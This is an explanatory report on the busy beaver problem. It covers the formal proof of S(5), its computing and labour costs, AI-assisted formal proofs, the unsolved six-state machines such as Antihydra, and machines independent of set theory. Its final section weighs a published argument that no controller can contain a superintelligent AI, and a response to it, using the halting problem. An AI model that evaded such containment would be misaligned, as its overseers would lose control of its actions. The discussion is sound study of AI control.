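Eight such rounds take the list from 0, 2, 4, 0 to 2, 4, 12, 4. The next round causes an overflow instead, which gives 0, 2, 2, 8, 12, 0. Three more regular rounds lead to 0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 0, which is the starting list with two more powers of 2. Xu proves that a list of the form 0, 2, 4, …, 2²ᵏ, 0 always leads to 0, 2, 4, …, 2²ᵏ⁺², 0, with exactly one overflow on the way. The machine therefore never halts.

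Yuan and Blanchard (2024) argue informally in *Skelet #17 is irregular* that no finite automaton could have certified that this machine never halts. If the last entry of a list is too large compared with the rest, the encoded number reaches 0 before it changes direction, and the machine eventually halts. But the last entry has no upper limit in the real run, so an automaton can't reject all large values. It would have to determine whether the entry is too large for that particular list.

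Skelet #17 was the only holdout left in an intermediate version of *Coq-BB5*. In May 2024, mxdys finished a Coq proof for this machine, almost 7,000 lines long, which completed the proof of S(5). Xu writes that mxdys adapted it from Xu's paper, first sketched in 2023, while Blanchard and colleagues describe it as a different proof.

### How far an explanation carries

The sporadic proofs required far more understanding than the automaton certificates. A brute-force search can produce a certificate for a machine whose behaviour nobody has studied. For most of the sporadic proofs, someone had to work out what the machine was computing before they could state what had to remain true.

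People sometimes saw this long before a program could use it. In 2003, Georgi Georgiev marked the Finned Machines as easy to prove by hand, although that year's program hadn't settled them. The other eight sporadic machines were among the 43 he listed as unsolved.

Ten of the 13 machines belong to the two families of five, so explaining one machine was a good start on the others in its family. However, Ligocki's analysis of the Shift Overflow Counters produced an informal proof for only one of them, and busycoq has a separate file for each machine in both families. Similar behaviour suggests what kind of invariant to look for, but someone still has to find the right invariant for each machine's table of rules and prove that it holds.

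An explanation can also become an automatic method. Blanchard and colleagues mention a later extension of Repeated Word List that can handle irregular machines, and contributors report that it settles the Finned Machines. So whether a machine needs its own proof depends partly on which deciders exist at the time.

Nothing guaranteed that people would be able to explain all 13 machines. bbchallenge notes that, of the busy beaver problems it tracks, only the one with five states and two symbols has irregular machines but no Cryptids. A Cryptid is a machine that no one has proved halts or runs forever, and the answer seems to depend on a hard mathematical problem. Researchers may understand its rules completely and still be unable to prove whether it halts.

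## What the proof cost in computing, labour and time

An online community took more than two years to produce the proof of S(5), which can be checked on a laptop in about 45 minutes. General methods settled nearly all of the 181,385,789 machines, but a large part of the labour went into a few dozen of them.

### Running an algorithm inside a proof

*Coq-BB5* uses proof by reflection, in which someone proves once that an algorithm gives only correct answers and then has the proof assistant run it. *Coq-BB5* therefore does not contain a written-out proof for each machine.

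Suppose we have to prove that each of a million long numbers is even. We could write each one as 2 times another number and check the multiplication. Or we could prove once that a number is even whenever its last digit is even, and then have a program check the last digits. The second method takes some thought at the start and almost none for each number.

With a decider, the steps are:

1. Write the decider as a program in Coq's own language.
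2. Prove a lemma that if the decider returns NONHALT for a machine, that machine never halts.
3. Have Coq run the decider on a particular machine.
4. If the result is NONHALT, apply the lemma.

The procedure that lists the machines works the same way. Its computation ends with an empty queue, and a lemma proves that this implies S(5) is at most 47,176,870. Running the 1989 champion shows that S(5) is at least that number. Blanchard and colleagues note that the Coq proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, also uses reflection.

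The method depends on how fast the proof assistant can run programs. *Coq-BB5* at first took about 13 hours to check. Contributors then put the 12 largest branches of the tree in separate files so that processor cores could check them in parallel. Later they switched to `native_compute`, which makes Coq compile programs to machine code before running them.

| Version | Elapsed time | Core time | Core time per machine |
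|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 hours | 13 hours | 0.26 milliseconds |
| Separate files, 13 cores | 3 hours | 39 hours | 0.77 milliseconds |
| Separate files and `native_compute`, 13 cores | 45 minutes | 9.75 hours | 0.19 milliseconds |

The last two columns assume that the original version used one core and that the later versions used all 13 throughout. Some cores probably finished early, so the true core times for the later versions are likely lower. On these figures, the elapsed time fell by a factor of 17 but the amount of computing fell by only about a quarter, so most of the speedup came from doing the work in parallel.

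The time needed per machine varies widely around the average of 0.19 milliseconds. Nearly 97 per cent of machines need at most 130 simulation steps. The champion needs 47,176,870 steps, about as many as 363,000 machines running for 130 steps each.

### The computing that the 45 minutes leave out

The check starts from answers that other programs had already found. It doesn't repeat the search for the settings that *Coq-BB5* stores for thousands of machines, or the search for the 40 certificates. Part of the certificate search ran for several weeks. Even on a single core, three weeks would be 504 core-hours, about 50 times the core time of the whole check.

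It also doesn't include the 2022 simulation that produced the seed database, the long runs that first found Skelet #1's cycle, or the deciders that the final proof didn't need. Nobody has published a total for all this. The 45 minutes cover only checking the result again, which anyone with a laptop can do.

### Two years of labour

Tristan Stérin launched bbchallenge in March 2022, and mxdys completed the proof 26 months later. Writing it up for human readers took more than another year, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *This Month in Beaver Research* (*TMBR*, 2025). *TMBR* (2026) lists Stérin's talk on the paper in June 2026 at STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science.

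The paper names 19 people and the collaboration itself as authors. By the time of the paper, about 400 people had posted some 135,000 messages on the project's chat server, including some sent after the proof and some about other busy beaver problems. Most contributors were students or worked in software, and had no academic post. Nobody recorded their hours, so any estimate of the work in person-years or money would be unreliable.

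Some of this labour went into reproducing and checking other people's deciders. Contributors shared more than 20 collections of decider programs, in languages from C to Haskell. The Coq proof made the reproductions unnecessary, but it reused most of the ideas behind them.

*Coq-BB5* has 27,274 lines of Coq and 638 lemmas. Another 10,553 lines and 319 lemmas include the proofs imported from busycoq. The number of machines that needed individual attention was tiny:

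| What each machine needed | Machines | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Only the standard deciders | 181,377,537 | nearly all |
| A stored setting or a long simulation | 8,175 | 1 in 22,000 |
| A stored certificate | 40 | 1 in 4.5 million |
| A link to a machine with a proof | 24 | 1 in 7.6 million |
| Its own proof | 13 | 1 in 14 million |

The proof for Skelet #17 is almost 7,000 lines long, nearly a fifth of the combined total. If every machine had needed a proof that long, the full proof would have had more than a trillion lines. Nine of the 19 authors are credited with work on the 13 sporadic machines. The last cases also delayed the result. mxdys first released a version of *Coq-BB5* with 82 machines unsettled, then one with only Skelet #17 left, and then the full proof.

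The general deciders also took a lot of labour, and people had been working on some of the ideas since 2003. But that labour doesn't grow with the number of machines. Once the n-gram method had been proved correct, it could be used on six million machines without extra human effort for each one.

### Twenty-two million questions in seven months

In September 2024, shortly after the announcement of S(5), the mathematician Terence Tao launched a project of similar scale that finished much faster. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 50 contributors answered 22,028,942 algebra questions by 14 April 2025, with the proofs checked in Lean.

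The questions are about magmas, which are sets with an operation that combines any two elements into one, as addition does with whole numbers. A magma may obey laws, such as the rule that x + y always equals y + x. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked, for each ordered pair, whether every magma that obeys the first law also obeys the second.

The collaboration on S(5) adopted formal proof late, but the Equational Theories Project used it from the start. Contributors claimed tasks on GitHub, and an automatic system prevented two people from claiming the same one. The system also checked each submitted proof with Lean. People still reviewed the submissions, but they didn't have to judge whether a stranger's long argument was correct or ask someone else to reproduce it.

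The problem was also easier to divide up than the busy beaver problem, where a proof about one Turing machine rarely settles another. If law A implies law B and law B implies law C, then A implies C, so many answers follow from others. Each law also has a mirror image, with the operation's two inputs swapped, so an answer about two laws also holds for their mirror images. Contributors had to formalise only 10,657 positive answers and 586,925 negative ones, or about one question in 37. A single small magma could give many of the negative answers at once, because it obeys some laws and breaks others.

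The algebra project could also use existing theorem-proving programs. If one law implies another, a finite proof always exists that rewrites one side of the second law into the other. There is no guarantee that a nonhalting machine can be proved never to halt, and the busy beaver community had to invent most of its deciders.

Both projects spent a lot of effort on a few hard cases. Bolan and colleagues estimate that perhaps two dozen negative answers, or about one question in 900,000, needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. When the project restricted the questions to finite magmas, it could not answer one question or its mirror image.

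The two projects differ in too many ways to tell exactly how much time formal proof saved. Most plausibly, contributions were easy to check because of how the work was organised, and most were easy to find because of the structure of the problem. Using Lean from the start didn't make the hardest cases quick.

### What AI has changed

The labour figures for S(5) come from a period when people did this work almost entirely without AI. Blanchard and colleagues report that nobody used AI code completion to write *Coq-BB5* and that its use in the earlier deciders is unlikely. They also mention a 2024 test in which AI systems proved 58 of the first 100 lemmas of the S(4) proof.

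Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, asked models to prove in Lean whether each of 200 machines with one to four states halts or runs forever. With 16 attempts per machine, the best model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 57.5 per cent, and some other specialised provers solved none. Writing the proofs was much harder than finding the right answers, which the researchers could do by running each machine for one step more than the known busy beaver value.

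In *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (February 2026), Stérin reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in the S(4) proof with no human help after the initial prompt. The model estimated from its own records that this had cost about $234, or 91 cents per lemma, but Stérin wasn't sure the figure was right.

Others in the discussion objected that the published proof was probably in the model's training data. Stérin agreed, but he had disguised and shuffled the lemmas, and he found that only four of the 258 proofs matched the originals, each one or two lines long. In earlier runs the model had searched the internet when it got stuck, so Stérin blocked its access.

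The more important limit on this result is that people had already written the lemmas. Deciding what to prove and in what order is a large part of the work in a formal proof. Stérin concluded that people could now concentrate on those decisions and leave the details to a model.

The model did both parts of the work in another of Stérin's tests. This test used Fractran, a language in which a program is a list of fractions. At each step, the computer multiplies the current whole number by the first fraction in the list that gives another whole number, and it halts if none does. Claude proved in Lean that one such program never halts. Nobody had analysed the program before, and the model found its own intermediate lemmas.

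A month later, Jason Yuen used the same model on the last 140 undecided Fractran programs of size 21. It proved that none of them halts, which settled the busy beaver value for that size at 31,957,632. The March 2026 BusyBeaverWiki newsletter reports both this result and much slower human work on three machines with three states and three symbols. Those machines had informal proofs, but more than 200 days passed before mxdys finished formalising them.

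AI then took on larger projects:

- In July 2026, Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the S(5) proof into Lean. According to BusyBeaverWiki, only Skelet #1 and Skelet #17 were missing on 14 July, and the translation was complete on 25 July.
- In August, a contributor known as carrino used Claude to solve a four-state variant of the busy beaver problem. Machines in this variant don't have to halt, and the score is the last step at which a machine uses a chosen state. BusyBeaverWiki gives the value as 32,779,478.
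- In September, contributors settled noticeably more six-state machines than before, and BusyBeaverWiki gives the growing use of AI as a major reason.

The Lean translation is the easiest of these to compare with the original work. Its speed shows that moving a very large proof from one proof assistant to another no longer has to take years of human work. But Claude had a complete proof to follow, so we can't infer how long it would have taken to find that proof.

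### Discovering what a machine computes

A Google DeepMind team has automated part of the analysis that most of the sporadic machines needed. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, describe a system built on the company's Gemini models that looks for exact rules summarising many steps of a run, like the rule for the champion's block of 1s. It works in four stages:

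1. A program runs the machine for five million steps and looks for tape patterns that keep coming back with different block lengths.
2. Gemini writes a short program to predict the next block lengths from the current ones. It can test its guess by starting the machine from any tape it chooses.
3. If the program predicts every recorded case correctly, Gemini writes an informal proof of each rule and revises it in response to criticism.
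4. A group of AI agents turns the argument into a Lean proof, with a limit of 72 hours.

The choice of tapes in stage 2 matters because an ordinary run of a machine may never reach the case in which it halts. The six-state machine Antihydra, for example, halts if one block is empty when another has an odd length. A rule based only on the observed run would miss this case and predict a block of length −1. When Gemini starts the machine from such a tape, the machine halts, and Gemini can correct the rule.

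The team started with 1,094 undecided six-state machines and 69 undecided machines of other sizes. The first two stages picked out 52 candidates. The system proved exact rules for 26 of them, including 11 six-state machines with no previously published analysis. Several of the 11 came from a later run, in which a newer Gemini model had access to all the earlier results.

None of these 11 sets of rules shows whether its machine halts. Dos Santos and colleagues provisionally call the machines Cryptids, using the word for any undecided machine with an exact, compact description. The busy beaver community uses it more narrowly. Someone may still find a short argument that decides some of the 11 machines, now that the rules are available.

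AI has therefore reduced the work of proving stated lemmas and translating finished proofs, and it can now do some of the analysis that used to require a specialist. People still had to check that the theorems expressed the intended claims. The DeepMind team did this by hand for the 11 new machines, but not for all of the 15 that others had already analysed.

### Why length is a poor measure of cost

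The hours spent on a formal proof are rarely recorded, and its line count can be a misleading substitute. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof had 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version with 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported computer checks that confirmed this version.

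The first version is about 450 times as long as *Coq-BB5* with its imported proofs, and the second is only twice as long. Both prove the same theorem. They also show that a 744-state Turing machine mentioned by Blanchard and colleagues never halts, because it encodes the Riemann hypothesis and halts only if the hypothesis is false. The shorter version didn't necessarily take less work to produce. If it came from shortening the longer one, the total work increased as the number of lines fell.

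The same problem appears in smaller proofs. About 70 per cent of Claude's proofs for the S(4) lemmas were shorter than the originals, but a member of the discussion looked at five of them and found that they were shorter mainly because they put several commands on one line. A certificate for a five-state machine may be very short even if finding it took weeks.

For AI-written proofs, the amount of text the model generates is a better guide to the cost of the search. Anthropic reports that a team of agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks and produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Claude's run on the S(4) lemmas produced about 438,000 tokens, so the Fermat project produced almost 14,000 times as many. This ratio is only a rough comparison of cost, because prices differ between models and the counts leave out the text that the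 models read.

### A costing template

Anyone planning to verify a large set of cases can estimate the resources needed in five categories. For a single agent, the cases might be groups of starting situations instead of different programs.

| Entry | Value for S(5) | Known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 181,385,789 | Only an upper limit |
| Cost per easy case | About 0.19 milliseconds of core time | Yes, from a trial run |
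| Expected residue | 77 nonhalting machines after the three main deciders, 13 of which needed their own proofs | No |
| Cost per residual case | From a link to another machine's proof to almost 7,000 lines of Coq | No |
| Checking time | 45 minutes on 13 cores | Roughly, once the checker works |

The total effort is the number of easy cases times the average effort for each, plus the effort spent on each remaining case, on the final check and on building the methods. The effort of building the methods is the same however many cases they later settle. The Equational Theories Project knew its exact number of cases on the first day because it had a fixed list of laws. For S(5), the number of cases became certain only when the proof was complete.

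A trial run can give a good estimate of how much work the easy cases will take, but it may well miss very hard ones. A random sample of a million machines from the five-state list would have about a 7 per cent chance of including any of the 13 sporadic machines. A smaller version of the problem can also mislead. The three main deciders settle every four-state machine, so anyone who relied on that result would have expected them to settle every five-state machine too.

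Past successes also make the remaining cases look cheaper to settle than they are. OpenAI said in 2026 that it had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. A project that has to settle every case must pay for the failed attempts too, and some cases may stay open however much it spends. It is safer to limit spending on the remaining cases and to decide beforehand what the project can still claim if it reaches that limit before settling them all.

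## Why the method has not finished the six-state machines

Adding a sixth state makes the list of machines about 180 times as long, from 181,385,789 to roughly 33 billion. The extra length alone would not make the check impractical. At the five-state average of 0.19 milliseconds of core time per machine, 13 cores could finish in less than six days. Even if six-state machines took ten times as long on average, the check would take about two months.

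Blanchard and colleagues report that contributors have written part of the six-state enumeration in Coq, along with about 2,000 individual proofs that machines never halt. That is one proof for every 16.5 million machines, compared with one for every 14 million at five states. Machines that need their own proof are therefore about as rare at six states as at five, but there are many more of them, and some are far harder than any five-state machine.

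### How many machines are left

On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list of holdouts had 608 entries, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The list groups equivalent machines into one entry, and it has 1,303 machines if each is counted separately. Contributors' separate informal count, kept in a spreadsheet, stood at 998.

Other published figures are larger mainly because they are older. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* (2026) gives 1,314, the length of mxdys's list in January 2026, again with equivalent machines counted once. Blanchard and colleagues give about 1,214, which matches the list mxdys shared on 28 February, now stored as BusyBeaverWiki's *File:BB6 holdouts 1214.txt* (2026).

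| Date in 2026 | Holdouts, counting equivalent machines once |
|---|---|
| January | 1,314 |
| 28 February | 1,214 |
| Start of August | 1,064 |
| 31 August | 999 |
| 30 September | 797 |
| 30 October | 608 |

The number of unsolved machines has fallen faster since August, partly because of the growing use of AI. Families of similar machines also still tend to be solved together, as they were at five states. The September report on BusyBeaverWiki lists 31 similar counters among the machines that mxdys removed from the unsolved list on 24 September.

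Running the old methods for longer has achieved much less. One contributor ran an existing program with much higher limits on 2,728 holdouts and solved 11. The weighted automata that settled 17 five-state machines were too slow to be useful on the six-state machines, even with settings too weak to settle those 17. By contrast, a new version of Finite Automata Reduction settled 113 of 1,534 holdouts when mxdys first applied it.

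### Halting runs too long to simulate

A computer can run every halting five-state machine until it halts, since none takes more than 47,176,870 steps. This is impossible for six-state machines, and their record has quickly grown too large to write in ordinary notation.

| Date | Longest known six-state run, in steps |
|---|---|
| January 1990 | about 8.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| December 2007 | about 2.6 × 10²⁸⁷⁹ |
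| June 2010 | about 7.4 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ |
| May 2022 | about 10↑↑15.6 |
| June 2025 | about 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 |

The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 10↑3 is 10³. Two arrows make a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. (The decimals in the table come from an extension of the notation to heights between whole numbers.)

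The current record, read from the right, starts with a tower of about eight 10s. The value of that tower is the number of 10s in a second tower, whose value is the height of a third. *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) points out that nobody could physically write out such a number in standard notation. Blanchard and colleagues use a simpler and weaker bound, S(6) > 2↑↑↑5. The three arrows mean repeated tower-building, so 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of 2s whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 2s.

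People can still prove that such a machine halts if they find exact rules for its behaviour, like the rule for the five-state champion's block of 1s, which grows by about two thirds in each round. The 2022 six-state champion puts its current number into an exponent in each round, and after 15 rounds the number is a tower of about fifteen 10s. The rule that applies next depends on the number's remainder after division by 3, which people can calculate without writing out the number.

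The calculation works because the remainders of powers repeat. For example, the powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 4, 1, 2, 4, 1 and so on when divided by 7. The remainder of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ depends only on where 1,000 falls in this cycle of three, and since 1,000 is one more than a multiple of 3, the remainder is 2. If the exponent is also a huge power, the same method gives its position in the cycle, and can be repeated for each exponent up the tower.

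One of the holdouts could still halt later than the current record. Contributors have run all the holdouts for 10¹³ steps, and most of them for 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵, but the record is vastly larger. According to BusyBeaverWiki, in August 2026 a contributor known as prurq simulated four holdouts until they halted, and others proved that four more halt, though one of those proofs is informal. Finding the machine that halts last may require a shortcut that nobody has discovered yet.

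### Antihydra

For other machines, called Cryptids, people know exactly what happens in every round but can't prove that they run forever. The best known is Antihydra, 1RB1RA_0LC1LE_1LD1LC_1LA0LB_1LF1RE_---0RA, which mxdys reported in June 2024. It halts only if it reads a 0 in state F.

From time to time, Antihydra's tape holds a block of a 1s, a single 0 and a block of b 1s, with the machine in state E on the blank cell to the right. Call this A(a, b). BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a proof of what happens next:

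- If b is even, a goes up by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2.
- If b is odd and a is at least 1, a goes down by 1 and b becomes (3b + 3)/2.
- If b is odd and a is 0, the machine halts.

| Step | Configuration | b is | Effect on a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | A(0, 4) | even | +2 |
| 58 | A(2, 8) | even | +2 |
| 169 | A(4, 14) | even | +2 |
| 419 | A(6, 23) | odd | −1 |
| 919 | A(5, 36) | even | +2 |
| 2,128 | A(7, 56) | even | +2 |
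| 4,841 | A(9, 86) | even | +2 |

The first block acts as a counter that starts at zero, gains 2 for every even value of b and loses 1 for every odd value. Antihydra halts when it has to subtract 1 from zero, so it halts if and only if, at some point, there have been more than twice as many odd values of b as even ones.

If odd and even values were as random as coin tosses, this would be very unlikely by now. Let r be the chance that the balance ever falls to one below its present level. Half the time it does so at once. The other half of the time it rises by 2 and must then fall by 3, which has probability r³. So r = ½ + ½r³, and the relevant solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. (Another solution is 1, but the balance rises by half a unit per round on average, so a fall isn't certain.)

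The machine has to fall a + 1 levels to halt from a balance of a, which has probability 0.618 to the power a + 1. At the start, when a is 0, halting is more likely than not. By A(6, 23), the chance is down to about 3.4 per cent. Blanchard and colleagues use a balance of about 1.07 billion and estimate the chance at 4.84 × 10 to the power of −224,394,395. Contributors have since followed Antihydra for 2³⁸ rounds, or about 275 billion, and the balance is now above 137 billion, so the chance of halting under the model is below 10 to the power of −28 billion.

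This isn't a proof, because each value of b is determined by the last, not chosen at random, and the machine could still halt from a large balance. From A(4, 29), for example, it would pass through A(3, 45), A(2, 69) and A(1, 105) to A(0, 159), where it halts. However large a is, a block of length 2ᵃ⁺¹ − 3 gives a + 1 odd numbers in a row and reduces the balance to 0. After 2³⁸ rounds, the actual b has about 161 billion binary digits, so its size doesn't rule out such a run. A proof has to use a property specific to the sequence that starts from 4.

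One of the bad models that Blanchard and colleagues warn about gives the six-state machine 1RB0LE_1LC1RA_---1LD_0RB1LF_1RD1LA_0LA0RD a halting probability of 1, but the machine runs forever. Nobody has found such a flaw in the model for Antihydra, but its tiny halting probability depends on the assumption that odd and even values behave like coin tosses.

That assumption is close to an old problem in number theory. Apart from a fixed shift, the values of b are the whole-number parts of K × (3/2)ⁿ for some constant K. Kurt Mahler asked a similar question about the fractional parts of such sequences, which is still unanswered. A proof that the relevant fractional parts spread out evenly would show that about half the values of b are odd in the long run. The balance would then have to grow eventually, but finishing the proof would also require a bound on when the growth takes over, so that a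 computer could check every round before then.

On 21 November 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still named Antihydra as an obstacle to finding S(6). The machine has only 11 rules, yet nobody has been able to prove the safety property that it never reads a 0 in state F.

### Other Cryptids

BusyBeaverWiki lists nine six-state Cryptids that probably run forever, including Antihydra. It also has ten entries for machines that probably halt, and one of those entries covers a family of 16 machines. Another machine has an estimated three in five chance of running forever.

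Researchers studying Space Needle, one of the nine, are looking for a power of 2 in a fast-growing sequence of numbers. In September 2026 a contributor known as Seiji computed 100 million terms and found none. In binary, a power of 2 is a 1 followed only by 0s. The last term has 94,125,050 binary digits, but the longest run of 0s at the end of any term was 25, about what one would expect of random numbers.

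The machines that probably halt may be even bigger obstacles to finding S(6). Someone could use a general theorem about odd and even numbers to prove that Antihydra never halts, without computing another round. But if a machine halts in an unpredictable round, the only way to find that round may be to compute all the earlier ones. Someone would then have to work out how long the run was, in case it beats the record.

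People disagree about which machines count as Cryptids. Blanchard and colleagues include one whose behaviour reduces to applying a simple rule repeatedly to two numbers, starting from 1 and 2. If the first number is smaller, the rule doubles it and adds 1, then subtracts its old value from the second. Otherwise, the rule subtracts the second number from the first, then replaces the second with four times itself plus 2. The pairs begin (1, 2), (3, 1), (2, 6), (5, 4), (1, 18). The machine halts if the two numbers are ever equal.

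BusyBeaverWiki now lists this machine only as a potential Cryptid, because nobody has linked it to a known hard problem. There is still some reason to expect difficulty. BusyBeaverWiki's *TYBR* reports that Amir Ben-Amram proved in 2015 that rules of this general type can carry out any computation, even with only two numbers or only two cases. The game has both restrictions, and contributors suspect that rules this limited can still carry out any computation.

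### Machines that search for a contradiction

A third kind of machine can't be settled with the axioms that mathematicians use. One example is the 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. A program can list ZF's axioms, and therefore every proof from them. The machine goes through these proofs and halts if it finds one of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's theorem ZF can't prove this.

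This means ZF cannot prove the value of S(748) either. ZF can prove the result of any finite computation, including that this machine is still running after S(748) steps. If ZF could also prove the value of S(748), it could prove that the machine never halts.

Researchers compete to build the smallest such machine. The first explicit bound was 7,910 states, and by August 2025 Andrew Wade had reduced it to 432. One of Wade's savings was to leave out an axiom whose absence makes no difference to whether the theory is consistent. AI then made progress much faster. A Twitter user known as Mira used GPT-6 Astra to find a machine with a claimed 387 states on 22 September 2026 and had reached 256 by the end of the month. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists what followed:

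| Date in October 2026 | States | Formal proof in Rocq |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October | 335 | none listed |
| 13 October | 254 | yes |
| 19 October | 230 | yes |
| 21 October | 215 | yes |

If ZF is consistent, it therefore can't prove the value of S(215). Since the value of S(5) has a proof, the first value that ZF can't prove is one of S(6) to S(215), according to BusyBeaverWiki. Aaronson has conjectured that ZF can't prove the value of S(20) and that Peano arithmetic, a weaker theory about whole numbers, can't prove the value of S(10). When a reader asked about this after the 2025 record, he replied in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the guess should probably come down.

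One theory may be able to prove that a machine runs forever when another can't. On 16 November 2026, a contributor used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent, according to a wiki report that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes. If New Foundations is consistent, it can't prove that this machine runs forever. But the report also describes a Lean proof that New Foundations is no stronger than much simpler theories, which ZF can prove consistent. ZF can therefore prove that the machine never halts. The smallest machine known to be undecidable in ZF still has 215 states.

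### Hard problems and missing axioms

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 settled whether two machines that encode the hypothesis halt, one with 744 states and one with 120 that Joseph Shunia had described in September. Deciding them had looked hopeless only because nobody had found the proof.

No discovery of that kind can settle the 215-state machine within ZF. Proving that it never halts requires assuming something stronger, such as the consistency of ZF or the existence of certain very large infinite sets. The stronger theory also has a machine that searches it for contradictions. According to BusyBeaverWiki, a contributor known as Legion built one in February 2026 for set theory with an added axiom about large sets called subtle cardinals.

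| States | Machine halts only if | How someone could prove that it never halts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | odd values outnumber even ones by more than two to one (Antihydra) | a new argument about this sequence |
| 25 | Goldbach's conjecture is false | a proof of the conjecture |
| 120 and 744 | the Riemann hypothesis is false | the proof of November 2026 |
| 192 | New Foundations is inconsistent | a proof in ZF |
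| 215 | ZF is inconsistent | only a proof from axioms beyond ZF |

Nobody knows whether Antihydra is beyond ZF, like the 215-state machine, or only unsolved so far, like the Riemann machines. If it halts, ZF can prove that it does, because a complete record of the run is a finite proof. So Antihydra can be beyond ZF only if it runs forever. There is no evidence yet that it is beyond ZF, and most of the hard problems that mathematicians have solved did not need new axioms.

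### Will anyone ever prove S(6)?

Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). They present this partly as a joke, continuing "a long standing tradition of hope", since Radó had called the four-state case hopeless and Brady had made the same prediction about S(5). But they also have serious reasons, because a proof has to settle Antihydra and the other Cryptids and rule out an undiscovered machine that runs longer than the current champion before halting. Brubaker, in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, likewise reports that researchers don't expect the value any time soon.

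Brady's failed prediction about the five-state machines is weaker evidence against the similar prediction for six states than it may seem. Brady could only guess that the five-state machines included a very hard problem, but researchers have already found such problems among the six-state machines and written down their exact rules.

The list of undecided six-state machines could shrink to a few dozen and then stay there for decades. Blanchard and colleagues report that only four machines remain undecided for three states and three symbols. One of them probably halts, but nobody has proved it. If it does halt, it will run for far longer than that category's current record of more than 10¹⁷ steps.

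The word "never" is the best reason to doubt the prediction. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years, and Antihydra has been known for only two and a half years. AI systems have also become much better at this kind of mathematics since Blanchard and colleagues wrote. A proof that Antihydra runs forever now seems possible. A proof of the value of S(6) is much less likely, because it would require settling every Cryptid on the list, including those that may halt after more rounds than anyone can compute.

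## Agents whose behaviour can always be decided

Antihydra is hard to settle partly because its tape is unlimited. A lift's controller has a fixed amount of memory, so the halting problem may seem irrelevant to it. But some researchers have used the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a sufficiently capable AI system.

### The argument from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, make this argument about a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. It goes like this:

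1. The machine runs a program R on data D, which describes the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output.
2. To contain the machine, a controller must work out beforehand whether running R on D would harm people, and block the run if and only if it would.
3. The machine can imitate any Turing machine, so R and D may amount to any program with any input.
4. No controller can answer the question about harm correctly for every program and every input.
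5. Therefore no controller can contain the machine.

The proof of step 4 works like the proof of Rice's theorem. The program first runs a Turing machine T, which harms nobody because it has no contact with the outside world, and then carries out an instruction that harms people. The program therefore does harm exactly when T halts.

The proof is correct, but the requirement in step 2 is stricter than safety needs. A cautious controller could answer UNKNOWN for any program it can't settle, as the deciders for five-state machines do, and block that program. It would block some harmless programs but never let a harmful one through. For example, T in the proof is harmless whatever it computes, so a controller could allow only programs that lack the harmful instruction. Those programs could still carry out any computation.

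In the proof, harm is one labelled instruction, but in practice people can do harm by sending an ordinary message, and a controller that blocked all messages would make most systems useless. This serious obstacle to containment comes from the difficulty of defining harm, not from the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues also used busy beavers to argue that inspecting a superintelligent machine for harm must be harder than inspecting a tiny Turing machine. When they wrote, the exact busy beaver values were known only for machines with fewer than five states, and about 40 five-state machines were unsettled. The proof of S(5) has since settled all of those machines, but the comparison still holds for six-state machines. They also noted that the methods for settling machines must become more complex without limit as the number of states grows.

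### One program instead of all programs

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

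Whether a given program halts on a given input is always decidable in the technical sense, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" gives the correct answer. But sometimes nobody knows which of the two is correct, as with the Turing machine Antihydra.

CSER adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That may be true of programs written by hand, but nobody designed Antihydra, which turned up in a search through all six-state machines. Only about one in 25 million machines of that size is undecided. Still, a trained neural network also comes from a search, so its developer can't rely on having written it to be predictable.

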